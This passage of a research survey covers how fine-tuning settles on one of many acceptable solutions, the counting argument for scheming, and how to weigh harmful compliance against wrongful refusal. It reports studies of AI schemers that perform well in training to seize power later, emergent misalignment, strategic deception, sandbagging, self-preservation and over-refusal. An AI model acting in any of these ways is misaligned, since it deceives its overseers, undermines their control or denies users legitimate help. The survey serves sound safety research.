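The first term favours the solution with the lower loss, and the second favours the one with the lower λ. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, A and B have equal losses, and B's λ is larger by 1. The first term is then zero and the second is log 10,000, or 9.21, so B has 1/10,000 of A's mass. For B to have the same mass as A, its loss per example would have to be lower by 9.21/10,000, or about 0.0009.

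If each example is a 200-token answer, that is less than 0.000005 per token, far smaller than the differences researchers usually notice between fine-tuning runs. Two runs that look equally good on a loss chart may therefore not be equal in the sense this theory requires.

The balance changes with the amount of data, because n grows faster than log n. Suppose A is simpler, with a λ lower by 100, but B's loss is lower by 0.01 per example. The two are equally probable when n/log n is 100/0.01, or 10,000, which happens at about 117,000 examples. The posterior favours A below that number and B above it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore warn that even if the training data describe the intended behaviour perfectly, a simpler and less accurate solution can be more probable until there are enough examples. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot could make this worse,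 since compression trades some accuracy for simplicity.

The theory could explain why training on bad financial advice reaches the general solution rather than the narrow one. A model that behaves badly everywhere doesn't need to detect whether a question is about money, so its λ may be lower. This is a conjecture, and Zhang and colleagues did not estimate λ for their models.

### How gradient training differs from Bayesian inference

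Gradient training follows one path from one starting point and stops after a set number of steps, about 300 in Zhang and colleagues' schedule experiments. It may therefore never reach a region with a large posterior mass if that region is far away or behind a barrier. The order of the examples, the learning rate and the tiny changes to the starting weights that Kwok and colleagues tested can all affect where a run ends, but the posterior doesn't depend on them.

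The comparison above leaves out the prior, which is a further problem for fine-tuning. A sensible prior for a fine-tune would favour weights close to the base model's. If it made the region around A 10,000 times less probable than the region around B, it would cancel A's advantage in the first example. A solution's distance from the base model could therefore matter as much as a modest difference in λ.

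Some evidence still suggests that training resembles Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. During training, the models first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher λ. A Bayesian posterior would make the same switch as the number of examples grew. The smaller final volume of Scherlis and Belrose's deliberately damaged image classifier is also consistent with the theory. Both results come from small models, so for language models the formula is better used to suggest hypotheses than to calculate which fine-tune a developer will get.

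### The counting argument for scheming

Some researchers have tried to predict the outcome of training by asking which kind of acceptable model is more numerous. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines this argument for what he calls schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later and use it for goals that extend beyond the training episode. A schemer could pass every test a developer runs, so it would belong to the acceptable set.

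The argument depends on how many different goals would lead a model to score highly in training. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing the task or obtaining the reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, from paperclips to happiness, because performing well in training would serve any of them. There are therefore more possible schemers with high scores than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

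Carlsmith calls this the "strict" counting argument and does not rely on it, since training might favour one class of model over the other. He compares it to guessing that Bob will have Chinese food for dinner because there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, when Bob might prefer Mexican food. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. He puts the probability of scheming at roughly 25%, given models sophisticated enough to do it and training methods like those of 2023, and says he is "just pulling a number from my gut".

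The argument also assumes that scheming would protect the model's goal. Carlsmith doubts this in places, because training continues to adjust a model after it starts to scheme and might change the goal anyway.

He also considers a related argument, that schemers can have such varied goals that some are bound to be simpler than honesty or helpfulness. He thinks this advantage in simplicity is small. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 such concepts, each takes only a millionth of the total. A capable model would need to represent these concepts anyway to understand what its training rewards.

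### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 different functions get every training example right. Hardly any of these functions get even half of the other questions right, so a simple count implies that the network will fail on new sums, but in fact it generalises.

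Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new images. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded an image classifier for mistakes on a separate set of images. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new images, where guessing would give 50%. Many were close in weight space to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

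Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the options are "scheming" and "not scheming", each gets 50%, but if every long-term goal is a separate option, scheming gets nearly all the probability. They think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

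In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger and others argued for counting programs or weight settings instead of functions, because a simple function can be written in many more ways than a complex one. Suppose a program has 100 bits. If a general rule for addition takes 40 of them, the other 60 can be anything, so 2^60 programs implement the rule. If storing the training answers takes 90 bits, only 2^10 programs do so, about a quadrillion times fewer. This count correctly predicts generalisation, for much the same reason that a low λ gives a solution more volume.

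Belrose objected that counts of programs are irrelevant to deep learning. On this view, the relevant weighting comes from drawing a network's initial weights at random, as in Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates. Fine-tuning would need a different weighting, because it starts from the base model's weights.

Another participant questioned what counting the possibilities adds once they have weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Defenders of the argument replied that solutions people wouldn't want make up most of the weight, not just most of the possibilities. No one in the exchange calculated those weights for a real network.

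The two sides also disagree about whether better training data would help. Critics pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always on the right. Moving the coin in about 2% of training episodes was enough to fix this. A defender replied that a schemer would also behave correctly in those episodes, so they couldn't rule one out. The reply seems right for a model that already understands its training and has long-term goals, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a model.

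### What raw counts can show

Counting the acceptable models can show that the training data allow more than one outcome, but not which outcome training will produce. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, gives a general form of the counting argument in which the more numerous outcome is more likely only "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. For neural networks there is almost always such a reason, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

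Emergent misalignment is a good test of both positions. The great majority of functions that reproduce a set of bad financial advice would answer other questions with nonsense. Fine-tuned models usually answer coherently, so a raw count of functions gives the wrong prediction here too. But Belrose and Pope also claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise "the way humans want". Models that become broadly harmful after narrow training are a clear exception, so training can favour simple, coherent behaviour without favouring safe behaviour.

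The strict argument therefore provides very little evidence for scheming. The hazy one is a fair reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it can't support a probability like 25%. The overfitting parody doesn't support 0.1% either, because showing that an argument for scheming fails doesn't show that training avoids scheming.

### What researchers want to find out

In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute asks for a theory that could predict where a training run will end. It describes the possible outcomes as attractors and phases, terms from physics for the states a system tends to settle into. It asks which measurements distinguish these outcomes, and suggests the training loss and the local learning coefficient as candidates. It also asks whether the starting weights, learning-rate schedule or order of the data reliably determines which outcome a run reaches.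 If developers could monitor these measurements during training, they might be able to intervene before a run settled on a harmful solution. Another question is how much of the variation in behaviour on new inputs is due to chance.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want more research on interpretability, which would let developers read the structure a model has learned, and on what they call "patterning", which would let developers choose training data to produce a particular structure. They expect reinforcement learning to be harder to understand, because the model's own actions affect the data it learns from. They consider the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far, and reply that engineers built steam engines without much theory but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures and temperatures.

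*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* is a more experimental proposal for studying which policy a language model learns by default when several have similar losses. It suggests building a set of tests that each train a model on a narrow dataset and measure some broader trait, as studies of emergent misalignment do. Researchers could then change one part of training at a time, for example by filtering the pretraining data or training the model to have a particular character, and see whether the default changes. This would not require a theory of the loss landscape, but it could only reveal tendencies that show up in behaviour. The proposal describes scheming as a kind of misalignment that is hard to select against by looking at behaviour.

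## What would it take to put different behaviours on one scale?

Most of the comparisons so far have covered one behaviour at a time, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests. But two fine-tunes usually differ in several behaviours at once, and a developer choosing between them might want a single number for how good each one is. People who propose such a shared scale may be making any of these claims:

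- We can rank two models on one behaviour. For example, one complies with harmful requests more often than the other.
- We can trade amounts of different behaviours against each other. For example, one percentage point less harmful compliance is worth seven points more wrongful refusal of harmless requests.
- One underlying quantity produces all the behaviours, as a fever produces both shivering and a headache.

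Trading one behaviour off against another doesn't require them to share a cause. A shopper can compare apples and train tickets by price although they have nothing else in common. Sharing a cause also doesn't tell us how much of one behaviour is worth giving up for another. Suppose fine-tuned models differ only in strictness, and stricter models refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. Strictness then explains both refusal rates, but knowing which of two models is stricter doesn't tell us which is better.

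### What each claim requires

Measurement theory studies when numbers represent something faithfully. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens's 1946 classification of scales to AI. On an ordinal scale, such as leaderboard positions, only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as training time in hours, also has a true zero.

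Ranking models on one behaviour requires only an ordinal scale. Any two models must be comparable, and if A is more harmful than B and B more than C, A must be more harmful than C. Rates on a fixed list of prompts always meet these conditions. A broader notion such as "harmfulness" may not, because a model can do better on one list of prompts and worse on another, as one model fine-tuned by Vishnubhotla and colleagues did.

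Adding or multiplying ordinal grades can produce results that depend on arbitrary labels. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, scores each reply that isn't a refusal as

S = H × (E + N)/8,

where H grades the hazard of the question from 1 to 5, and E and N grade from 1 to 4 how usable the reply is and how much new risk it adds. A reply with top marks to a question of hazard 2 scores 2 × 8/8 = 2. A reply with E = N = 2 to a question of hazard 4 scores 4 × 4/8, which is also 2. If the hazard levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, in the same order, the second reply would score 4 and the first still 2. The tie is meaningful only if hazard 4 really is twice as bad as hazard 2.

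Trading one behaviour against another requires much more. The theory of additive conjoint measurement, which the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960 and Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed independently in 1964, sets out when it is possible. Suppose someone can rank every combination of a harmful-compliance rate x and a wrongful-refusal rate y. Their ranking has to be complete and consistent, and it also has to meet these conditions:

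- **Independence.** If they prefer 1% harmful compliance to 2% when both models wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests, they must also prefer it when both refuse 12%.
- **Double cancellation.** Suppose they prefer (1%, 9%) to (2%, 5%), and (2%, 12%) to (3%, 9%), with harmful compliance first in each pair. They must then prefer (1%, 12%) to (3%, 5%), because the two smaller trades add up to the larger one.
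- **No infinite priorities.** Enough change in one behaviour must be able to make up for a change in the other. Someone who would accept any number of wrongful refusals to prevent a single harmful reply fails this condition.

If the ranking meets these conditions and varies smoothly enough, there are functions f and g such that the person always prefers the model with the lower f(x) + g(y). Both functions are interval scales with the same unit, so we can calculate how much change in one behaviour would offset a given change in the other. However, the theorem starts from one person's preferences, so two people whose rankings both meet every condition can end up with different functions.

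The claim about a common cause needs statistical evidence instead. If one quantity produces all the behaviours, it should account for the correlations between them, leaving none among models with the same amount of it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests this for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, by fitting statistical models with one to ten dimensions and comparing how well they predict responses left out of the fit. It also checks whether models with the same estimated ability are equally likely to pass each item, regardless of developer. If they aren't, the same score means different things for different developers' models.

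### The candidate scales

In the table, p₀ and p₁ are the rates of a behaviour in two models, and σ(x) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

| Scale | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 100 × (p₁ − p₀) | Extra occurrences per 100 prompts |
| Log-odds | log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) | Proportional change in the odds |
| Divergence from a reference model | Σ p log(p/p_ref), averaged over prompts | How unlike the reference the model is |
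| Judge score | Average grade from 0 to 100 | How bad a grader considers the replies |
| Latent trait | Probability of passing an item = σ(a(θ − b)) | The model's position θ on an inferred trait |
| Expected harm | Σ attempts × chance of success × harm per success | Average damage in use |

**Percentage points and log-odds** can measure the same change very differently. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point, but in log-odds they are 0.70 and 0.04. If every occurrence does equal damage, percentage points are the better measure of damage, since each rise adds one occurrence per 100 prompts. Log-odds reflect that the first rise doubled the rate of the behaviour while the second hardly changed it.

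Percentages and log-odds always rank models the same way on one behaviour, because log-odds rise whenever the percentage does. But which of two changes is larger can depend on the unit. In percentage points, a rise from 50% to 55% is five times as large as a rise from 1% to 2%, but in log-odds it is less than a third as large (0.20 against 0.70).

Log-odds are also hard to interpret for rates near zero, where rates of the most serious harms should be. A rate of exactly zero has infinitely negative log-odds, so researchers often add 0.5 to the counts of both harmful and harmless replies. With that adjustment, going from no harmful replies in 2,000 to one raises the log-odds by 1.10, which is more than going from 1% to 2% does, even though that one reply could easily be due to chance.

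**Divergence from a reference model** has the same unit for every behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a model got better or worse. Suppose the reference complies with 2% of harmful requests. If we count only whether a model complies, a fine-tune that complies with 4% diverges by 0.011 bits per request, and one that complies with 0.5% diverges by 0.012. A fine-tune that switched from American to British spelling could diverge further than either. Divergence is useful for finding models that have changed, but it can't show whether the change matters.

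Judge scores depend on the judge's instructions, so the same score from two judges with different instructions may not mean the same thing. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) surveyed 76 papers on attacks against language models and found that 23 gave no definition of "harmful" and only five developed their own. The judges' instructions ranged from one line asking for a 1–5 harm rating to long rubrics with many rules.

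Even a detailed rubric involves choices about whether a high score on one part can offset a low score on another. *FUSE* (2026) scores harmful replies out of 100, with up to 25 points each for how complete the reply is, how easily someone could carry it out, how accessible the resources are, and how far it goes beyond public information. A complete and novel plan that nobody could carry out could score 50, the same as a reply with middling marks on all four parts.

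OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts replies into four levels of harmfulness, from negligible to high, based on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Comparing how many replies reach each level requires only an ordinal scale.

**Latent traits** come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The theory gives each model a trait level θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with θ. With a = 2 and b = 1, a model at θ = 0 passes 12% of the time, one at θ = 1 passes 50%, and one at θ = 2 passes 88%. Models that answered different items can still be compared on θ, which isn't true of raw pass rates.

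The zero and the unit of θ depend on the group of models used to fit it, so Perrier gives such scores as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. A θ of 1 for refusing harmful requests and a θ of 1 for truthfulness are each roughly one standard deviation above the average model, so they are equally unusual but not necessarily equally valuable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that a single trait fitted their benchmarks poorly.

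Higher isn't always better, either. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, studied propensities, meaning what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Their formula has an upper limit as well as a lower one:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_lower)) × σ(a(b_upper − θ)),

where A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Their example offers a model $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average and the others $10 and $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only models in between choose well. Adding θ for risk aversion to θ for some other trait would therefore not measure how good a model is.

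*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to narcissism, all on a scale from −3 to +3. The shared scale makes profiles easier to read, but nothing in the method makes +2 on one propensity equivalent to +2 on another. The levels are also imprecise. One language model wrote test items for particular ranges of the scale, and a second judged each item's range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly on only 30.5% of items, although both ends were within one level on 83.2%.

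**Expected harm** is the only candidate here meant to measure consequences directly. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate it for each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. For example, 10,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $5,000 of damage per success would give an expected harm of $1 million a year. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

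The numbers needed for a common scale are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their own parameter values as illustrative. They estimate total cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to set a threshold.

Expected harm also depends on how people use a model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the chance at each step. If h is 0.1%, the chance is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. So a fine-tune that is acceptable as a chatbot could be unacceptable as an agent that works alone for hours.

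Finally, dollars and deaths are different units of harm, so converting everything to expected harm can still leave behaviours on different scales. Laws sometimes imply an exchange rate. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risks as those that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds imply $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, although legislators may not have intended that comparison.

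### A trade-off between two models

Suppose a developer has to choose between these fine-tunes:

| Model | Harmful requests it complies with | Harmless requests it wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% |
| B | 1% | 12% |

If a percentage point of harmful compliance counts w times as much as a point of wrongful refusal, the total costs are

cost of A = 2w + 5 and cost of B = w + 12.

They are equal at w = 7. Below 7, A is better, and above 7, B is better.

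The break-even weight of 7 depends on the unit. In log-odds, the models differ by 0.70 on harmful compliance and 0.95 on wrongful refusals, so the break-even weight is about 1.4. It changes again if the developer counts individual replies. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. In 100,000 requests, A would give two harmful replies and 4,995 wrongful refusals, and B would give one harmful reply and 11,988 wrongful refusals. B prevents one harmful reply but adds 6,993 wrongful refusals, so it is the better choice only if a harmful reply is at least about 7,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A developer who sets w = 10 because they think one harmful reply is ten times as bad as one wrongful refusal would be treating it as about 10,000 times as bad, and would choose B even though A is better by their own judgement.

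Further testing of A and B would make the four percentages more precise but wouldn't reveal w. Evidence about consequences can help, for instance by showing how often a harmful reply leads to an injury, but someone still has to decide how many people's wasted time is as bad as that injury. Similarly, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind left the exact threshold for severe harm unspecified and considered it a question for society.

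Surveying people about how to weight each behaviour wouldn't produce a single answer. *PluriHarms* (Li et al., 2026) found that people disagree systematically about how harmful a prompt is, depending partly on their education and experience of toxic behaviour. A survey could find an average weight, but using it would be a choice about whose judgements count.

Researchers usually choose a weight themselves. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) gives safety and over-refusal equal weight for general use and recommends a higher weight on safety where the risks are greater. *SLIM* (2026), which introduces a method for merging models, also uses an equally weighted score:

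balanced safety = (refusal rate on harmful prompts + 100 − refusal rate on harmless prompts)/2.

A scores 96.5 on this measure and B 93.5. Equal weighting sets w = 1, which favours A in advance. The weight given to safety as a whole also matters. When the researchers left safety out of their overall average, SLIM fell from first to third of 11 methods on a Llama model.

A single developer may also want different weights for different requests. The grading instructions in *Pragma-VL* (2026) put all the weight on helpfulness for harmless requests, split it equally in grey areas, and shift it towards harmlessness as the risk increases. Building the weights into training changes the model itself as well as its score. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), halving the training weight on harmful examples made models answer more harmless requests but lowered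 one safety score from 0.96 to 0.86.

### When the weight doesn't matter

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every behaviour and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so without w they are incomparable. That doesn't make them equally good, because if they were, any model better than B would also be better than A. A third model that complied with 1% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 11% of harmless ones would be better than B but still incomparable with A.

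Real models are sometimes easier to choose between. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 models, including these five, which they tested on a benchmark called OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
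| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |

Qwen dominates Llama and Airavata, so it is better than both at any positive weight. DeepSeek beats Qwen only if w is below about 0.02, and Falcon beats it only if w is above about 54. Qwen is the best of this group for any weight between those values, so choosing it doesn't require knowing the exact weight. The upper limit is fragile because it depends on a difference of 0.16 points in harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that judges agreed much less about harmful compliance than about refusals.

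### One number or several

The case for a single number is mainly practical. A developer can release only one default model, so it needs a way to rank the candidates. Safety thresholds also have to be stated in some unit. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk refers to expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what a model can do. The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing DeepMind's. A common unit would let an outside auditor compare the two companies' requirements.

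A longer list of separate scores is also less likely to show that one model is better on every behaviour. If two models were equally likely to be ahead on each behaviour, independently of the others, one model would be ahead on all of them half the time with two behaviours, but only 0.2% of the time with ten. When neither is ahead on all of them, the developer has to weigh the behaviours against each other anyway. Releasing B instead of A implies a weight of at least 7, if the developer cares only about these two rates. Stating the weight lets other people challenge it.

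The main argument for keeping the scores separate is that an average can hide rare or severe behaviour. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested four models that act through tools and graded their worst action in each episode from L0 to L6. Three models never did anything consequential, while attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 48% of the time. The average over the four models is 12%, which is not close to the rate for any of them. A filter on the available tools reduced the success rate to zero, but one episode, 2% of the total, still reached L4 by another route.

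Giving severe actions a large weight could correct for badly chosen averages like these, but it would multiply the uncertainty along with the harm. Suppose a severe reply counts 10,000 times as much as a wrongful refusal, with rates in percent. For a fine-tune that gave no severe replies to 2,000 test prompts, the earlier upper limit of 0.15% would add 1,500 to the total, while wrongful refusals would add only 5 or 12. The total would mostly reflect a guess about a behaviour that never occurred in the test. Two models with the same expected harm can also differ in ways people care about, for example if one causes many small losses and the other has a very small chance of causing a disaster.

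Another option is to limit one behaviour and optimise the other. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) limits safety losses and chooses the most helpful replies within that limit. A limit of 1.5% on harmful compliance would rule out A and leave B, with no need for w. But choosing the limit is still a value judgement, and the limit treats rates of 1.4% and 0.1% as equally acceptable.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. For A and B, a developer could publish all four rates, the break-even weight of 7, and the share of harmful requests expected in use. Readers who disagree about w could then see whether that changes which model they would choose.

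## Do fine-tuned models in fact differ along one dimension?

If one underlying quantity produced all of a model's behaviours, a fine-tuned model that was worse than another on one behaviour would usually be worse on the rest. A developer could then compare the two models on that quantity alone. Researchers have looked for such a quantity in tables of test scores and in models' internal activations.

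### How much variance one component carries

The statistical test starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each behaviour. The researcher rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. With k behaviours, its share of the total variance is

share = (largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix) / k.

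For two behaviours with a positive correlation r, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1 + r and 1 − r, so the first principal component's share of the variance is (1 + r)/2. That is 95% at r = 0.9 and 60% at r = 0.2. The 60% is only 10 percentage points above what two uncorrelated behaviours would give. If k behaviours all correlate with one another at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, or 28% for ten behaviours at r = 0.2.

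When there are few models, chance inflates the first component's share of the variance, because even random columns correlate somewhat in a small table. In parallel analysis, researchers generate many random tables of the same size and keep a component only if it explains more variance than the corresponding component does in 95% of those tables.

The first component can account for most of the variance without running from good to bad. If two behaviours have a correlation of −0.9, it accounts for 95% of the variance, but models further along it are better at one behaviour and worse at the other.

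Factor analysis, a closely related method, sets aside the variance specific to each behaviour, including measurement noise, and tests whether a few shared factors explain the correlations between behaviours.

### Fine-tunes with the same misalignment rate

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight instruction-tuned models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tunes. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and abusive language, on a pool of 3,202 test items. For each fine-tune, they left out items on the subject of its training data. A behaviour's score is the rise in its rate as a share of the largest rise possible,

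Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 60% to 68% gives a score of 0.2.

They then compared these profiles with the single misalignment rate that most studies report, which comes from eight open-ended questions. The rate explained 59.5% of the variance in the profiles, and a rate from 56 questions explained 64.2%. If these figures come from linear regressions, the first principal component must explain at least 64.2%, because no other single number can explain more. One dimension would then capture most of the variation among these fine-tunes.

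Much of that variation is between base models, though. The average score over all behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. A developer who has already chosen a base model would not see that difference among its fine-tuned versions.

A single number describes fine-tunes less well when they have the same misalignment rate. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions. In the median pair, the largest difference on any one behaviour was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the researchers resampled the test items for a single fine-tune. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero but an average discrimination score of 0.18. The misalignment rate explained 79% of the variance in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variance in deception. Behaviour profiles differed most at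 low and moderate misalignment rates, where models that pass a safety test would be.

The gaps in deception depend partly on the scale. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, with rates of 46% to 70%, so a score of 0.2 means a rise of only 6 to 11 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on each dataset only once, so they can't tell how much of any gap comes from the random seed.

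### Studies of released models

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied working style, not safety. It analysed 27,803 records of 80 models carrying out tasks as AI agents, and kept 79 measurable habits that were stable within a task, carried over to other tasks and distinguished between models. Two factors, planning ahead and analysing before acting, together explained 78% of the variance in the agents' actions. Four more explained 71% of the variance in their language.

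Zhao and colleagues analysed actions and language separately, so they could not have found one dimension covering both, but each analysis produced more than one factor. The factors also changed in different directions over time, with newer models planning more (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) but using less of the polite, cooperative language that Zhao and colleagues call "responsible" (−0.68).

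Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the estimated abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and found almost no correlation (0.01) between the first two. They consider at least two dimensions well supported and are less sure about the third.

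Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77, so refusal strictness is not a scale from unsafe to safe. The mean correlation among the eight benchmarks was only 0.10, even though one factor explained nearly half of the variance, because negative correlations like these cancel positive ones in the average.

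OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations and found a similar mean rank correlation, 0.107. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, more than the 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance, but most of the variance remained unexplained.

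Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran an experiment to change many behaviours at once, which gives better evidence about causes than a correlation. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. This model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than one trained with the same compute on ordinary data alone. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Some behaviours therefore seem to share causes. But the main experiment rewarded fifteen traits together, so its gains could be several separate improvements.

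*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) comes closest to finding a single dimension. Across 24 models and 37 behaviours, the first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%, and only the first passed parallel analysis. Strategic deception correlated almost perfectly with the first component (loading 0.963), but sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, correlated only weakly (0.232), and self-preservation did not follow the general pattern.

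The paper also reports an internal consistency (Cronbach's α) of 0.978, but this adds little evidence that the models differ along one dimension. For standardised scores, α is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of behaviours and r is the mean correlation between them. With 37 behaviours, even a mean correlation of 0.2 would give an α of 0.90.

*Pressure Reveals Character* raises the concern that the general factor might simply be capability. Capability scores are strongly correlated. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models. But a large first factor doesn't guarantee that one factor is enough. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), in 2024 Ilić and Gignac needed two factors to fit a leaderboard's results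 acceptably, although one of the two influenced every benchmark.

Ren and colleagues had already tested safety benchmarks for this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They calculated a general capability component, which explained about 70% of models' performance across benchmarks, and correlated it with scores on common safety benchmarks. A high correlation suggests that a safety benchmark largely measures capability. They add that a low correlation does not necessarily mean the benchmark is good.

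### How selection shrinks correlations

If a developer accepts only models above a capability threshold, the accepted models vary much less in capability, so any general factor that reflects capability is also much weaker among them. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose two standardised behaviours x and y have a correlation of r across all models, and

y = r·x + e,

where e is variation unrelated to x, with a variance of 1 − r². A developer now keeps only models with similar values of x, which reduces the standard deviation of x to a fraction u of what it was. The variation in e stays the same. The covariance of x and y becomes ru² and the variance of y becomes r²u² + 1 − r², so the correlation among the remaining models is

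r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the numerator is 0.24, the variance of y is 0.42 and r′ is 0.37. The first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 69%, although the equation connecting the two behaviours hasn't changed. If scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold has to be strict to have quite this much effect, but milder ones also matter:

| Models kept, ranked on x | Remaining spread of x | Correlation of x and y | First component's share |
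|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.80 | 90% |
| Best half | 60% | 0.63 | 81% |
| Best tenth | 41% | 0.48 | 74% |
| Best hundredth | 31% | 0.38 | 69% |

Selecting models on a combined score can reverse a correlation. If two behaviours contribute equally to the loss, models in a Rashomon set with a very small margin all have nearly the same total loss. A model that is worse on one behaviour must be better on the other, so the correlation is close to −1, even if it was positive among models in general. One dimension would again explain nearly all the variance in the two behaviours, but it would represent a trade-off between them.

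So a single dimension that describes how all models differ may not describe how the acceptable ones differ. For example, among D'Amour and colleagues' equally accurate fine-tuned models, accuracy on HANS hardly predicted accuracy on other stress tests.

### Directions inside the models

Similar scores can fail to reveal a shared internal cause, so researchers also compare activations. They usually average a layer's activations over each of two contrasting sets of text, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. A direction is better evidence of a common dimension if it also predicts or changes behaviour that wasn't used to calculate it.

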